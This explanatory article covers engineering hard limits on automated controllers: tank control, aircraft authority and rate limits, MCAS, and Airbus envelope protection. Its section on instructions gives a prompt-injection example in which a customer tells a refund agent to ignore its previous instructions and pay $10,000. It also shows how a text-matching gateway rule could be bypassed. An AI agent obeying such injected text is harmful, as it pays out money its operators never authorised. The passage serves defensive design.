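# Engineering hard limits on what automated controllers can command

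## What a hard limit is and where it sits

In control engineering, a hard limit is a bound that neither a machine nor its operator can exceed while the device enforcing it works. Aircraft, stock markets and chemical plants depend on such limits because they let machines issue commands that no person approves one by one. Flight computers move control surfaces, trading programs send orders to exchanges, and process controllers open and close valves. In each field, engineers and regulators have placed devices outside the machine's decision-making that cap, refuse or cut off its commands. The practice is much older than today's AI, but it has a new use now that companies let AI systems issue commands too. Nobody can yet verify the inner workings of a capable AI system as an engineer verifies a simple controller, so it matters whether an external limit would hold. That depends on how the limit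 works, and a water tank can show the basic mechanisms.

### The control loop

A water tank is ten metres tall and has a floor area of 20 square metres. A pump fills it through a pipe with a motorised valve, and customers draw water from an outlet at the bottom. The owner wants to keep the water level at 8 metres. A gauge sends the level to a small computer, which once a second sends the valve a number from 0 (closed) to 100 (fully open). The computer can calculate this number as 50 × (8 − level), raising negative results to 0 and reducing results above 100 to 100. The valve then stays fully open until the water reaches 6 metres, is half open at 7 metres and closes at 8.

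*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives the standard names for these parts. The gauge is a sensor, the computer is the controller, and the valve is an actuator, which carries out commands. The water level in the tank is the process being controlled, and the target of 8 metres is the set point. Together they form a control loop, because each command changes the level, the gauge measures the new level, and that measurement shapes the next command. The computer is an automated controller if no person approves each command, whether it runs one line of arithmetic or a large neural network. The same terms apply to an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions through software tools or machines. For an agent that handles refunds in a web shop, the customer's message and the order record are the measurements,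 and the payment system is the actuator.

Now suppose the gauge sticks at 5 metres. The controller keeps the valve fully open, and the pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour. If nobody is drawing water, the level rises 5 centimetres a minute and goes from 8 metres to the brim in 40 minutes. A typing error in the set point would have the same result.

### Five kinds of limit

The simplest protection caps the size of the command. If u is the opening that the controller commands, the valve receives max(0, min(60, u)), so it never opens beyond 60 per cent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this operation hard clamping, which leaves a command within the permitted range unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest permitted value. Engineers call a cap on how far a controller may move an actuator an authority limit. In the tank, the limit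 delays the overflow but does not prevent it. If the flow is proportional to the opening, the level now takes 67 minutes to rise from 8 metres to the brim.

A rate limit caps how fast the command may change, for example at one percentage point per second. It protects the pipework from the pressure surge caused by a valve slamming shut, and it turns a sudden faulty command into a gradual change that somebody may notice. It also slows good commands. At that rate, a fully open valve needs 100 seconds to close, even in an emergency. In trading, where commands are separate messages, the equivalent is a cap on how many orders a program may send in a given time.

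Unlike either cap, a limit on the resulting state applies to the water level itself, which must never exceed 9 metres, whatever the commands. The cut-off has to act before the water reaches 9 metres, because water keeps flowing while the valve closes. If the inflow is q, the floor area is A and the valve closes steadily over a time T, a further qT/2 of water enters and raises the level by qT/(2A). For this tank the rise is about 4 centimetres, so the cut-off can be no higher than about 8.95 metres. A slower valve or a faster pump would need a lower cut-off. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing states that break no rule at present from states in which the system can still avoid breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. If the car can brake at no more than a, its speed at distance d from the wall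 must stay below √(2ad).

The margin therefore depends on assumptions about the process, which can stop being true without warning. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a petrol tank overflowed in December 2005 and the vapour exploded. According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, the flow in the pipeline feeding the tank had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before, and the control-room supervisors did not know. Each minute of delay in closing a valve then let in 15 cubic metres of petrol instead of about nine.

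A cap on a running total catches a failure that the other limits miss. If the pipe at the bottom of the tank bursts, the level falls and the controller opens the valve to replace the loss. Every command stays within the authority limit and the rate limit, the level never comes near 9 metres, and the pump pours water into the ground until someone stops it. A flow meter that closes the valve after 200 cubic metres in a day would stop the loss after 3 hours and 20 minutes at full flow. However, somebody has to choose the figure in advance, and a day of unusually heavy but legitimate demand would also reach the cap.

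The last limit is the full stop, or kill switch, which ends all further commands at once. On the tank, it could be a button that cuts power to the valve, letting a spring push it shut. Whoever presses it need not know what has gone wrong, but stopping must be safe, as it is for a tank with a closed inlet but not for an aircraft in mid-air. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a stop command to stay in force until somebody deliberately releases it, and the release must permit a restart without causing one. The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. One reason for that caution comes from Buncefield, where the control-room screen showed a red "stop" button for closing the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and a number of the supervisors did not know.

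### Alarms, instructions, dispositions and approvals

Alarms are one of several safeguards that resemble hard limits but do a different job. The briefing note *Alarm handling* defines an alarm as a signal to an operator about a problem that needs the operator's attention and response. The alarm does not itself close a valve. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Even then, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a low-integrity alarm function to count as cutting risk by a factor of only up to 10, and that figure includes the operator taking the right action. After a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, where alarms had arrived faster than operators could respond,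 HSE recommended that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

The supervisors at Buncefield relied on alarms to control filling. Each of the eight used them differently, and when storage space was short they sometimes let the petrol rise past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" one. On the night of the accident, the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. All three alarms worked from its reading, which stayed below their thresholds, so none of them could sound.

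An instruction can work only through the controller's own processing. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds and a customer who tells it to ignore its previous instructions and pay $10,000 for a $149 order. The shop could forbid refunds above the order total in the agent's system prompt, the standing text that tells the model what its job is. Saboo and Dong call system prompts "soft constraints" because hostile text can get round them and their effect can change when a developer edits the prompt or updates the model. The model receives the refund rule as one more input, alongside the customer's message, and its output depends on how it processes both.

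A trained disposition is a tendency a model acquires in training, such as turning down implausible refund requests without being told to. It can be very reliable, and it can cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw. But ten thousand correct refusals are only evidence of how often the model refuses. They don't limit what it can pay out, as a cap in the payment software does. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue that the model's own reasoning is not enough as a sole defence, because current language models can still be manipulated and may respond differently to identical input. They argue that fixed restrictions in ordinary software are not enough either, because these lack context. For example, a $149 cap blocks a $10,000 payout but allows a fraudulent claim for $149.

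Human approval comes closer to a hard limit, because it comes from outside the controller and can stop a command. Díaz and colleagues want explicit confirmation from a person before an agent does anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting large amounts of data or authorising a significant payment. If the payment system blocks a payment that lacks this confirmation, that block is a hard limit. But a person still decides what gets through, and their judgement varies with how tired, hurried or well informed they are.

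### Hard and soft limits

A soft limit warns or resists, but the operator can deliberately go past it. Hospital infusion pumps have both soft and hard limits. According to the training module *Alaris® PC point-of-care unit*, a nurse who programs a dose beyond the soft limit gets an alert and can override it on clinical grounds. Beyond the hard limit, the pump accepts no override, and the nurse has to program the infusion again. *Fly-By-Wire* (2022), an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the Airbus strategy as hard limits on speed, attitude and angle of attack, and the Boeing strategy as soft limits.

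A pilot can remove even the Airbus limits by selecting a different mode, called Direct Law. A limit is therefore hard only for particular people and machines, in a particular mode, and while the device works. The tank's 9-metre limit is also a setting that someone chose and someone can change. If only an engineer with a key can change it, the limit is hard for the controller and the night shift. If the controller can write to the memory that holds the figure, the limit is soft, even if the manual calls it hard. At Buncefield, the security settings let all control-room staff change any parameter of the gauging system, including the alarm levels, though the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. The Machinery Regulation forbids a machine and its operators from changing the settings of the machine's safety functions where the change could create a hazard. For machines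 that learn, the ban also covers the learning phase.

### Three places for a limit

An engineer who wants to keep the water below 9 metres can put the limit in the controller's software, as a line that sends 0 to the valve whenever the gauge reading passes the cut-off. This costs almost nothing, and the line can use all the information the controller has, including its set point and next planned command. It catches mistakes elsewhere in the program, such as a mistyped set point. It does not help if the program freezes with the valve open, if an update deletes the line, or if the gauge sticks and gives the limit and the controller the same false reading.

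The second place for a hard limit is between the controller and the actuator, where a separate device passes on, trims or blocks each command. Hobbs and colleagues draw this device as a box with two inputs, the state of the system and the controller's command, and one output, the command sent to the actuator. The box changes the command as little as safety allows. It catches a bad command whether the cause is a bug, a frozen program or an intruder, because it doesn't depend on how the controller arrived at the command. It cannot catch problems that bypass it, such as a valve that jams open after a correct command, a second pipe into the tank, or a false reading from a gauge it shares with the controller.

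A device in this position also enforces only the rules somebody has written into it. Saboo and Dong put a gateway between their refund agent and the database to enforce such rules. In their demonstration code, the rule that limits the refund blocks any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the characters "149.00". An update that set a larger refund but contained those characters somewhere else would pass this rule. The gateway is in the right place, but the rule should compare the refund amount instead of searching for text.

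The third option leaves the control loop unchanged and adds a separate path beside it, with its own level switch near the top of the tank, simple logic and shut-off valve further up the pipe. Process plants use a more developed version called a safety instrumented system (SIS), which NIST describes as sensors, logic and final control elements that bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. On the tank, the separate path works when the gauge sticks, when the controller fails and when the motorised valve jams, which neither of the other two positions can manage. It does not protect against dangers that its sensor does not measure, such as the burst pipe or the wrong liquid in the tank. Some modern designs also connect the safety system to the ordinary controls, which makes the path less separate.

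A separate path does nothing visible for years, so it can fail without anyone noticing. The tank at Buncefield had an independent high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarms, that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and did not fit it, so a routine test could leave the switch disabled. The gauge was stuck as well, so nothing stopped the filling. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour cloud exploded just after six. The explosion injured over 40 people.

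Engineers accept such weaknesses because a limit is usually far simpler than the controller it bounds, so they can check the limit even when they cannot check the controller. Anyone can read max(0, min(60, u)) and confirm that it never exceeds 60, whether u comes from a line of arithmetic or from a neural network that nobody understands. Hobbs and colleagues similarly argue that more elaborate safety monitors get no harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, but they add that engineers using a monitor still need some confidence in the controller.

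## Authority limits and rate limits in aircraft controls

An autopilot moves the same control surfaces as the pilot, so a fault in the autopilot can steer the aircraft. In a runaway, a servo (the motor that moves the surface for the autopilot) keeps driving in one direction without a valid command. If it drives the surface to its stop, engineers call the result a hardover. The designers of early autopilots could not rule out these faults, so they limited how far or how fast the servo could move the surface, with limits chosen so that a pilot could still recover.

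### Why early systems had little authority

US certification practice originally assumed that the pilot could take over from the autopilot. In a 1999 Federal Register notice, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained that it had traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce the crew's workload without relieving them of responsibility for the flight path. Its test criteria therefore dealt mainly with how autopilot failures would affect the aircraft.

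A small authority suits stability augmentation systems well, because they damp out unwanted swings in an aircraft's motion with small corrections that need little servo travel. SKYbrary describes these systems as usually having low authority over a control surface. In the helicopter patent *Combined series and parallel servo control for aircraft*, the augmentation servo can supply only about 10 per cent of the total control motion, so if it jams at full extension, the pilot still has enough movement left to fly.

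The drawback of a small authority is that the servo can run out of travel, since holding a steady correction leaves less for the next gust. Griffith, Miller and Tribken (1978), in *Semi-automatic flight control system utilizing limited authority stabilization system*, added a position sensor and a cockpit indicator that shows when the actuator is at or near the end of its range, so that the pilot can re-trim the aircraft by hand and restore the servo's travel.

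Engineers could also make a hardover less likely. *A Fail-Operative Stability Augmentation System with Self-Test Capability* (1965) describes a system for the C-141 jet transport that takes a majority vote among three sets of sensors, which cuts the probability of a hardover by several orders of magnitude. This redundancy does not limit a hardover that still occurs, so the aircraft also needs a limit on the command or a pilot who can overpower it.

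### Clipping the size and speed of a command

Let u be the commanded position of a surface, in degrees either side of neutral, and let L be the authority limit. The limiter sends the actuator

y = max(−L, min(L, u)).

This is the hard clamp from the water tank, applied in both directions. A rate limiter also needs to remember its last output. If it runs once every Δt seconds and the permitted rate is R, then at step k it sends

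yₖ = yₖ₋₁ + max(−RΔt, min(RΔt, uₖ − yₖ₋₁)).

A rate limiter's output moves towards the command by at most RΔt per step, where R is the rate limit and Δt is the length of a step. With a limit of 0.5 degrees per second and 100 steps per second, the output can move at most 0.005 degrees per step.

Now suppose that a servo runs away at 5 degrees a second and the pilot disconnects it after 3 seconds. Without a limit, the surface moves 15 degrees. With an authority limit of 2 degrees, it moves 2 degrees and stops. With a rate limit of 0.5 degrees a second, it moves 1.5 degrees. The rate limit comes out slightly ahead here, but only because the pilot was quick:

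| Pilot disconnects after | No limit | Authority limit of 2° | Rate limit of 0.5°/s | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 15° | 2° | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| 4 seconds | 20° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| 8 seconds | 40° | 2° | 4° | 2° |

On a real aircraft, a mechanical stop would probably halt the surface well before 40 degrees. The authority limit caps the movement at 2 degrees however long the pilot takes, but the surface gets there in 0.4 seconds, before anyone can react. With only the rate limit, the movement starts small but grows until the pilot disconnects the controller. With both, the surface moves by the smaller of L and Rt, where L is the authority limit, R is the rate limit and t is the time to disconnection.

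Some autopilots used both kinds of limit. In *Fail-safe dual channel automatic pilot with maneuver limiting*, the same command goes to two servo channels through separate limiters for size and rate. For pitch, an accelerometer in each channel also adjusts the rate limit, so that a bad command cannot produce an excessive manoeuvre. If one servo fails and starts to load the aircraft, a brake clamps it, and the other servo takes over for a limited time until the pilot disconnects the system.

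### How long the pilot takes

The three seconds in the example come from certification practice, although the count starts later there. *ACJ 25.1329* (2022) sets out malfunction tests for autopilots, in which the test crew induces a fault. In climb, cruise and descent, the crew may begin to correct the fault only three seconds after the pilot has become aware of it, from the aircraft's behaviour or from a reliable warning.

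The FAA used the same delay in a 1968 circular, but one second for low approaches. It noted that the first sign of a malfunction would be a departure from the intended flight path, an abnormal control movement or a warning. It considered the delays reasonable because operating procedures already required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times.

Pilots also need time to recognize a runaway. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport accident investigator, gives the later guidance, which allows at least one second for recognition and then at least three for reaction. The runaway therefore lasts at least four seconds, as in the second row of the table. The unlimited servo then reaches 20 degrees instead of 15, and the rate limit no longer has an advantage over the authority limit.

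These figures are conventions for testing, and a crew facing several alarms may need much longer. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) recommends that manufacturers do more than apply a standard delay for the riskier failures on approach. If a failure is expected more than once in ten million flight hours, or would be hazardous or catastrophic without the pilot's help, the manufacturer should evaluate whether pilots can intervene adequately.

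### The delay that a rate limit adds

As with the water tank, a rate limit slows good commands too, but in an aircraft the effect can be worse than a slow response. Suppose a pilot commands a surface to swing smoothly 10 degrees each way, completing a full cycle every two seconds. To follow exactly, the surface would have to move at up to 31 degrees a second. If it can move at only 10 degrees a second, it swings back and forth at a constant speed, reaches only 5 degrees each way, and reverses a third of a second after the command does.

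If the pilot doubles the command to 20 degrees, the surface still swings only 5 degrees because it is already moving as fast as it can, but the lag grows to 0.42 seconds. In general, when the surface moves at its rate limit R throughout a cycle of T seconds, it swings RT/4 degrees each way. It lags a command of A degrees each way by (T/2π) × arccos(RT/4A) seconds, so a larger command increases the delay without moving the surface any further.

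A rate limit can turn a correction into an oscillation by delaying the control surface's response. The nose rises, the pilot pushes the stick forward, nothing seems to happen, and the pilot pushes harder. By the time the surface catches up, the nose is dropping too fast. The pilot pulls back, but that correction also takes effect late. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the pilot may be reacting normally and the delay in the aircraft may be at fault.

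Every actuator has a top speed, so every aircraft has a rate limit, even if no one chose it. Hess and Snell (1997), in *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators*, report that investigators implicated actuators stuck at their top speed in the 1992 crash of a YF-22, a prototype fighter that had gone into a serious pilot-induced oscillation. The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen that crashed in 1993 had also gone into a serious pilot-induced oscillation, but Hess and Snell say only that its actuators may have played a part. The Space Shuttle orbiter had a serious oscillation in its early free-flight tests, and its actuators also reached their rate limit. Hess and Snell note that probably no aircraft had ever gone through more simulator evaluation than the orbiter, which suggests that these cases are hard to find in advance.

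Their remedy is, perhaps surprisingly, another rate limiter, placed in software ahead of the actuator. An actuator at its top speed keeps going until it has nearly caught up with the command, even if the command has meanwhile turned back. The software version looks at how fast the command itself is changing:

yₖ = yₖ₋₁ + max(−RΔt, min(RΔt, uₖ − uₖ₋₁)).

This formula differs from the earlier one only in its last term, which is now the previous command instead of the previous output. The output reverses as soon as the command does. In a simulation where the command kept both versions at the limit almost constantly, saturation added an effective delay of 0.55 seconds without the software limiter and 0.12 seconds with it. Neither version followed the command well, but the shorter delay leaves a pilot less prone to oscillation.

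The limiter never makes up the movement it has clipped, so the surface can end up away from its commanded position. The feedback controller then needs an extra term to correct the remaining error, and this term slightly reduces the system's stability margins when nothing is saturated.

*Multiaxis Hardover Protection Apparatus for Automatic Flight Control Systems* (1987) describes a different compromise, in which a limiter sits between an autopilot's digital processor and the simpler analogue circuits it commands. The limiter allows fast commands at first, then lowers the permitted rate to a safe value over a set time. This lets brief, quick corrections through, but a processor stuck at full command can move the aircraft only slowly once the rate has fallen. The designer still has to choose how long the reduction takes, and a faulty processor can also move the aircraft faster during that time.

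### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both, flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS had an authority limit, and its commands on the Lion Air flight stayed within that limit.

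According to the FAA's (2020) review, the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they sit higher and further forward. Near a stall, this would have made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS was added to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. Pilots control pitch mainly with the elevators, smaller surfaces behind the stabiliser, which they move by pushing or pulling the column. The elevators can overcome a badly set stabiliser only up to a point.

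In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, out of 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel available. Flight tests then showed that it needed more movement at low speed, where control surfaces have less effect. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. Moving the stabiliser from neutral to full nose-down would have taken seven activations at the old limit, but KNKT points out that it needed only two uncorrected activations at the new one.

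MCAS could activate a second time because the limit applied to each activation separately. Each command moved the stabiliser from its current position. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The designers assumed that pilots would trim all the way back after each activation. Suppose instead that each activation adds m degrees and the pilot removes only c. After n activations, the stabiliser has moved n(m − c) degrees. If the pilot removes 2 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out after eight cycles, although no command has exceeded its limit. Clipping each command to L limits the sum of n commands only to nL, so the total can keep growing unless something also limits n.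 The same problem arises with stock-market orders, and market controls include caps on running totals.

On the Lion Air flight, a miscalibrated sensor set this off. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and the left one read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS used only the sensor belonging to whichever flight computer was in charge on a given flight, in this case the left. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

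After the Lion Air crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and MCAS started again. It activated more than 20 times over the last six minutes. The captain kept control by trimming firmly against it, then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo each movement. The aircraft was still descending when the force on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory maximum of 75 pounds for brief two-handed effort.

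On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back triggered a switch that cut off any electric command to move the stabiliser nose-down. This would have blocked MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back, since that is how an aircraft usually reaches a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore modified the switching so that the cut-off did not apply while MCAS was active. MCAS had its own authority limit, but the change suspended a limit that did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensor.

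### What the hazard assessment assumed

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and classified that failure in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that may reduce control or add to the crew's workload, two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined much of the design, because Boeing did not have to trace each possible cause of a major failure through a detailed failure analysis, and a probability of one in a hundred thousand was acceptable. The limit for a "hazardous" failure, the next category up, is one in ten million, which according to KNKT generally means comparing two sensors.

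The classification rested on assumptions about pilots, which Boeing told the NTSB it used for all its aircraft and had based on FAA guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and counter it through normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement as it came.

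Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees did not change the classification either, because Boeing treated the high-speed case as more critical, and the limit for that case had hardly changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone tested the full low-speed movement in the simulator. One passage records such a test, with a rating of "minor", but in its analysis KNKT finds that the simulator tests never reached 2.5 degrees. Either way, the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading behind the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other effects of a bad sensor, including warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed and a control column shaking to signal a stall.

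The pilots on the real flights reacted quickly at first. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to use them. Boeing had assumed that a crew would take at most three seconds to respond. In the old autopilot tests, three seconds was the time a pilot had to wait before correcting, and it was chosen to be pessimistic.

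A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before, with the same fault. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to cut power to the stabiliser motor, using a pair of switches meant for that purpose. They then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the switches too, but by then the stabiliser was already out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again.

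Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the larger limit and updated a system description, but it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists, who should have reviewed the change, may not have known about it. A panel of international regulators that the FAA set up found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, Reuters reported.

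### The redesign

Boeing's revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. When the angle of attack rises, MCAS can activate only once until the angle goes back down. Pressing the trim switches no longer resets it.

The third change limits the stabiliser's total movement. MCAS and the related speed-trim function now stop if the stabiliser passes a reference position, however many commands it took to get there. Boeing chose that position so that the crew can still control pitch "by using only the control column", as the FAA's directive requires (quoted in Aviation Today, 2020). The new limit applies to the stabiliser's position, whereas the old figure of 2.5 degrees limited only each change to it. Flight-envelope protection, by contrast, limits the state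 of the whole aircraft.

The FAA also addressed failures other than the one that had caused the accidents. A wider review found an extremely remote fault in the flight computers that could move the stabiliser without MCAS and would have required the pilots to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and stops false stabiliser commands. The FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

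## Flight-envelope protection: limits on the state of the aircraft

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft's speed, angles and loads within set bounds. Flight computers measure all of these and move the control surfaces as needed. A cap on one control surface, by contrast, doesn't adjust to the state of the rest of the aircraft. Ten degrees of elevator may be a mild correction at low speed but overload the structure at high speed. Airbus extended envelope protection to every critical limit with fly-by-wire controls, which it largely introduced on the A320 in 1988. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's or autopilot's inputs into electrical signals for the actuators, replacing the direct mechanical link between stick and surface. The computers can therefore block a command.

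### The protected quantities

The flight envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft stays controllable and its structure stays sound. Falkena, Borst and Mulder, in *Investigation of Practical Flight Envelope Protection Systems for Small Aircraft*, write it as

x_min ≤ x(t) ≤ x_max at every time t,

where x is a list of quantities such as airspeed, bank angle and load factor, each with its own lower and upper limit. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, give the limits that Airbus uses in normal operation:

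| Quantity | Meaning | Airbus limit | Danger beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Angle at which the wing meets the air | A maximum that depends on flap setting, among other things | Stall |
| Load factor | Lift divided by weight, in g | −1 to +2.5 g with flaps and landing gear retracted | Structural damage |
| Pitch | Angle of the nose to the horizon | 30° up, 15° down | Climb or descent too steep |
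| Bank | Sideways tilt of the wings | 67° | Turn too steep, or inversion |
| Speed | Airspeed or Mach number | Automatic nose-up demand near the maximum operating speed | Loss of control, high air loads |

The bank limit and the load limit are connected. In a level turn at bank angle φ, only part of the lift holds the aircraft up, so the load factor has to rise to 1/cos φ. This is 1.2 g at 33 degrees and just over 2.5 g at 67 degrees, so a level turn reaches both limits at nearly the same bank angle.

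A stall occurs when the angle of attack grows so large that the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots often think of it as flying too slowly, but the stalling speed changes with weight and manoeuvre. It is

V = √(2nW / ρSC),

where n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C the largest lift coefficient the wing can reach. At 2.5 g, the aircraft stalls at √2.5, or about 1.6, times its stalling speed in level flight. A limit on the angle of attack covers all these cases at once.

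Airbus limits the angle of attack in two steps, as described in the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigator. Above a first threshold, called alpha-prot, the position of the stick sets the angle of attack. Pulling the stick fully back gives the maximum allowed angle, alpha-max. If the pilot lets go, the computers lower the nose until the angle returns to alpha-prot. Both thresholds decrease as Mach number increases.

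However, the limits do not adapt to damage or ice. Lombaerts and colleagues point out that a wing with ice on it can stall well below the programmed maximum, so an aircraft can lose control without leaving its nominal envelope. They designed a system that recalculates the limits in flight. Airline crews tested it in a simulator on difficult approaches and landings, and it helped them significantly. The recalculated limits depend on a continuous estimate of how the aircraft is performing, so errors in that estimate can also make the limits wrong.

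### Where the protection acts

Falkena and colleagues compare three ways to stop an aircraft from banking past its 67-degree limit when the pilot demands 80 degrees.

Command limiting reduces the demand to 67 degrees before it reaches the control law, the software that turns demands into surface movements. The control law then works as usual. The designer needs a separate conversion for each control mode, because the same stick movement may command a bank angle in one mode and a roll rate in another.

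Control limiting lets the control law aim for a bank of 80 degrees but reduces its commands to the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, as the bank approaches 67 degrees. This requires converting the bank limit into limits on aileron movement, and one set of conversions works for every control law. The conversion is difficult because the ailerons determine how fast the bank changes, so the designer has to work out how much movement is safe at each moment. If a control law adds up past errors to correct them, the total keeps growing while the limit blocks the response, and the aircraft may overshoot later, a problem called integrator windup.

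A constrained control law has the limit built into its calculation. Falkena and colleagues use model predictive control, a method from the process industries, in which a mathematical model predicts how the aircraft will respond over the next several steps. For a single quantity, the computer looks for the commands that minimise

Σ [q(sᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + r(Δuᵢ)²], subject to x_min ≤ x̂ᵢ ≤ x_max.

Here sᵢ is the desired value at step i, x̂ᵢ is the predicted value, Δuᵢ is the change in the command, and q and r are the weights on tracking errors and control movements. The computer carries out only the first command, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Sometimes no set of commands satisfies every limit, so the designer has to decide in advance what the computer should do in that case. The limit's reliability also depends on the model's accuracy, and aircraft are hardest to model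 near the edge of the envelope.

In simulations of a light twin-engined aircraft, command limiting and predictive control both did better than control limiting. Falkena and colleagues preferred command limiting because predictive control's small extra gain did not justify its complexity. They call the comparison preliminary.

The comparison measured how well each method kept a working aircraft within its limits. Control limiting is better at catching errors in the control law itself because it acts on the final command, like the device between the water tank's controller and its valve. Airbus builds its protections into the control laws, which run on the flight control computers.

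### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

On Boeing's 777, warnings start and the controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears a soft limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed it. In Evans (1999), *Safety in Avionics*, an Airbus safety official and a pilots' union representative argue over which approach is safer.

The union's Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot, wanted pilots to be able to override the 2.5 g limit. Airliners have a 50 per cent structural margin above that limit, so the airframe should withstand about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit a mountain would risk damaging the aircraft, and Rogers argued that the computers should not prevent it. He suggested a button on the stick that would allow an extra half g with each press.

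Supporters of this view cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost an engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft rolled over and fell from 40,000 feet to 9,000 in two minutes. During the dive, the crew pulled more than 5 g, which tore off much of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco. Falkena and colleagues think everyone would very likely have died if the aircraft had blocked the commands that damaged it.

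John Lauber of Airbus replied that an Airbus would not have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to maintain speed. He also doubted that an override would help ordinary pilots, who rarely feel more than 1.25 g in their careers and could pull an aircraft from the edge of a stall into a full one. With hard limits, a pilot who sees terrain ahead can simply pull the stick all the way back, and the computers hold the best angle of attack, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. According to Evans, pilots lose less altitude this way than by flying the manoeuvre manually, and 100 feet often decides whether people survive such accidents. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, fitted to some fighters, flies the pull-up itself.

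The two men were partly talking about different situations. A wing flying at k times its level-flight stalling speed can produce at most k² g. An aircraft at 1.3 times that speed, as it might be on approach, stalls at about 1.7 g, so it cannot reach the 2.5 g limit and Rogers's override button would add nothing. Precise control of the angle of attack matters most there, which favours Lauber. At high speed the wing can exceed 2.5 g, so the button could make a difference.

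Accident statistics do not establish whether hard limits prevent accidents better than soft ones. Airbus reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. But Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in that group, so the figure is not evidence that hard limits work better. Newer airliners also differ from older ones in many other ways. Neither Airbus nor Evans reports a direct comparison, in which similar crews would face the same emergencies with each kind of limit.

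### Normal, alternate and direct law

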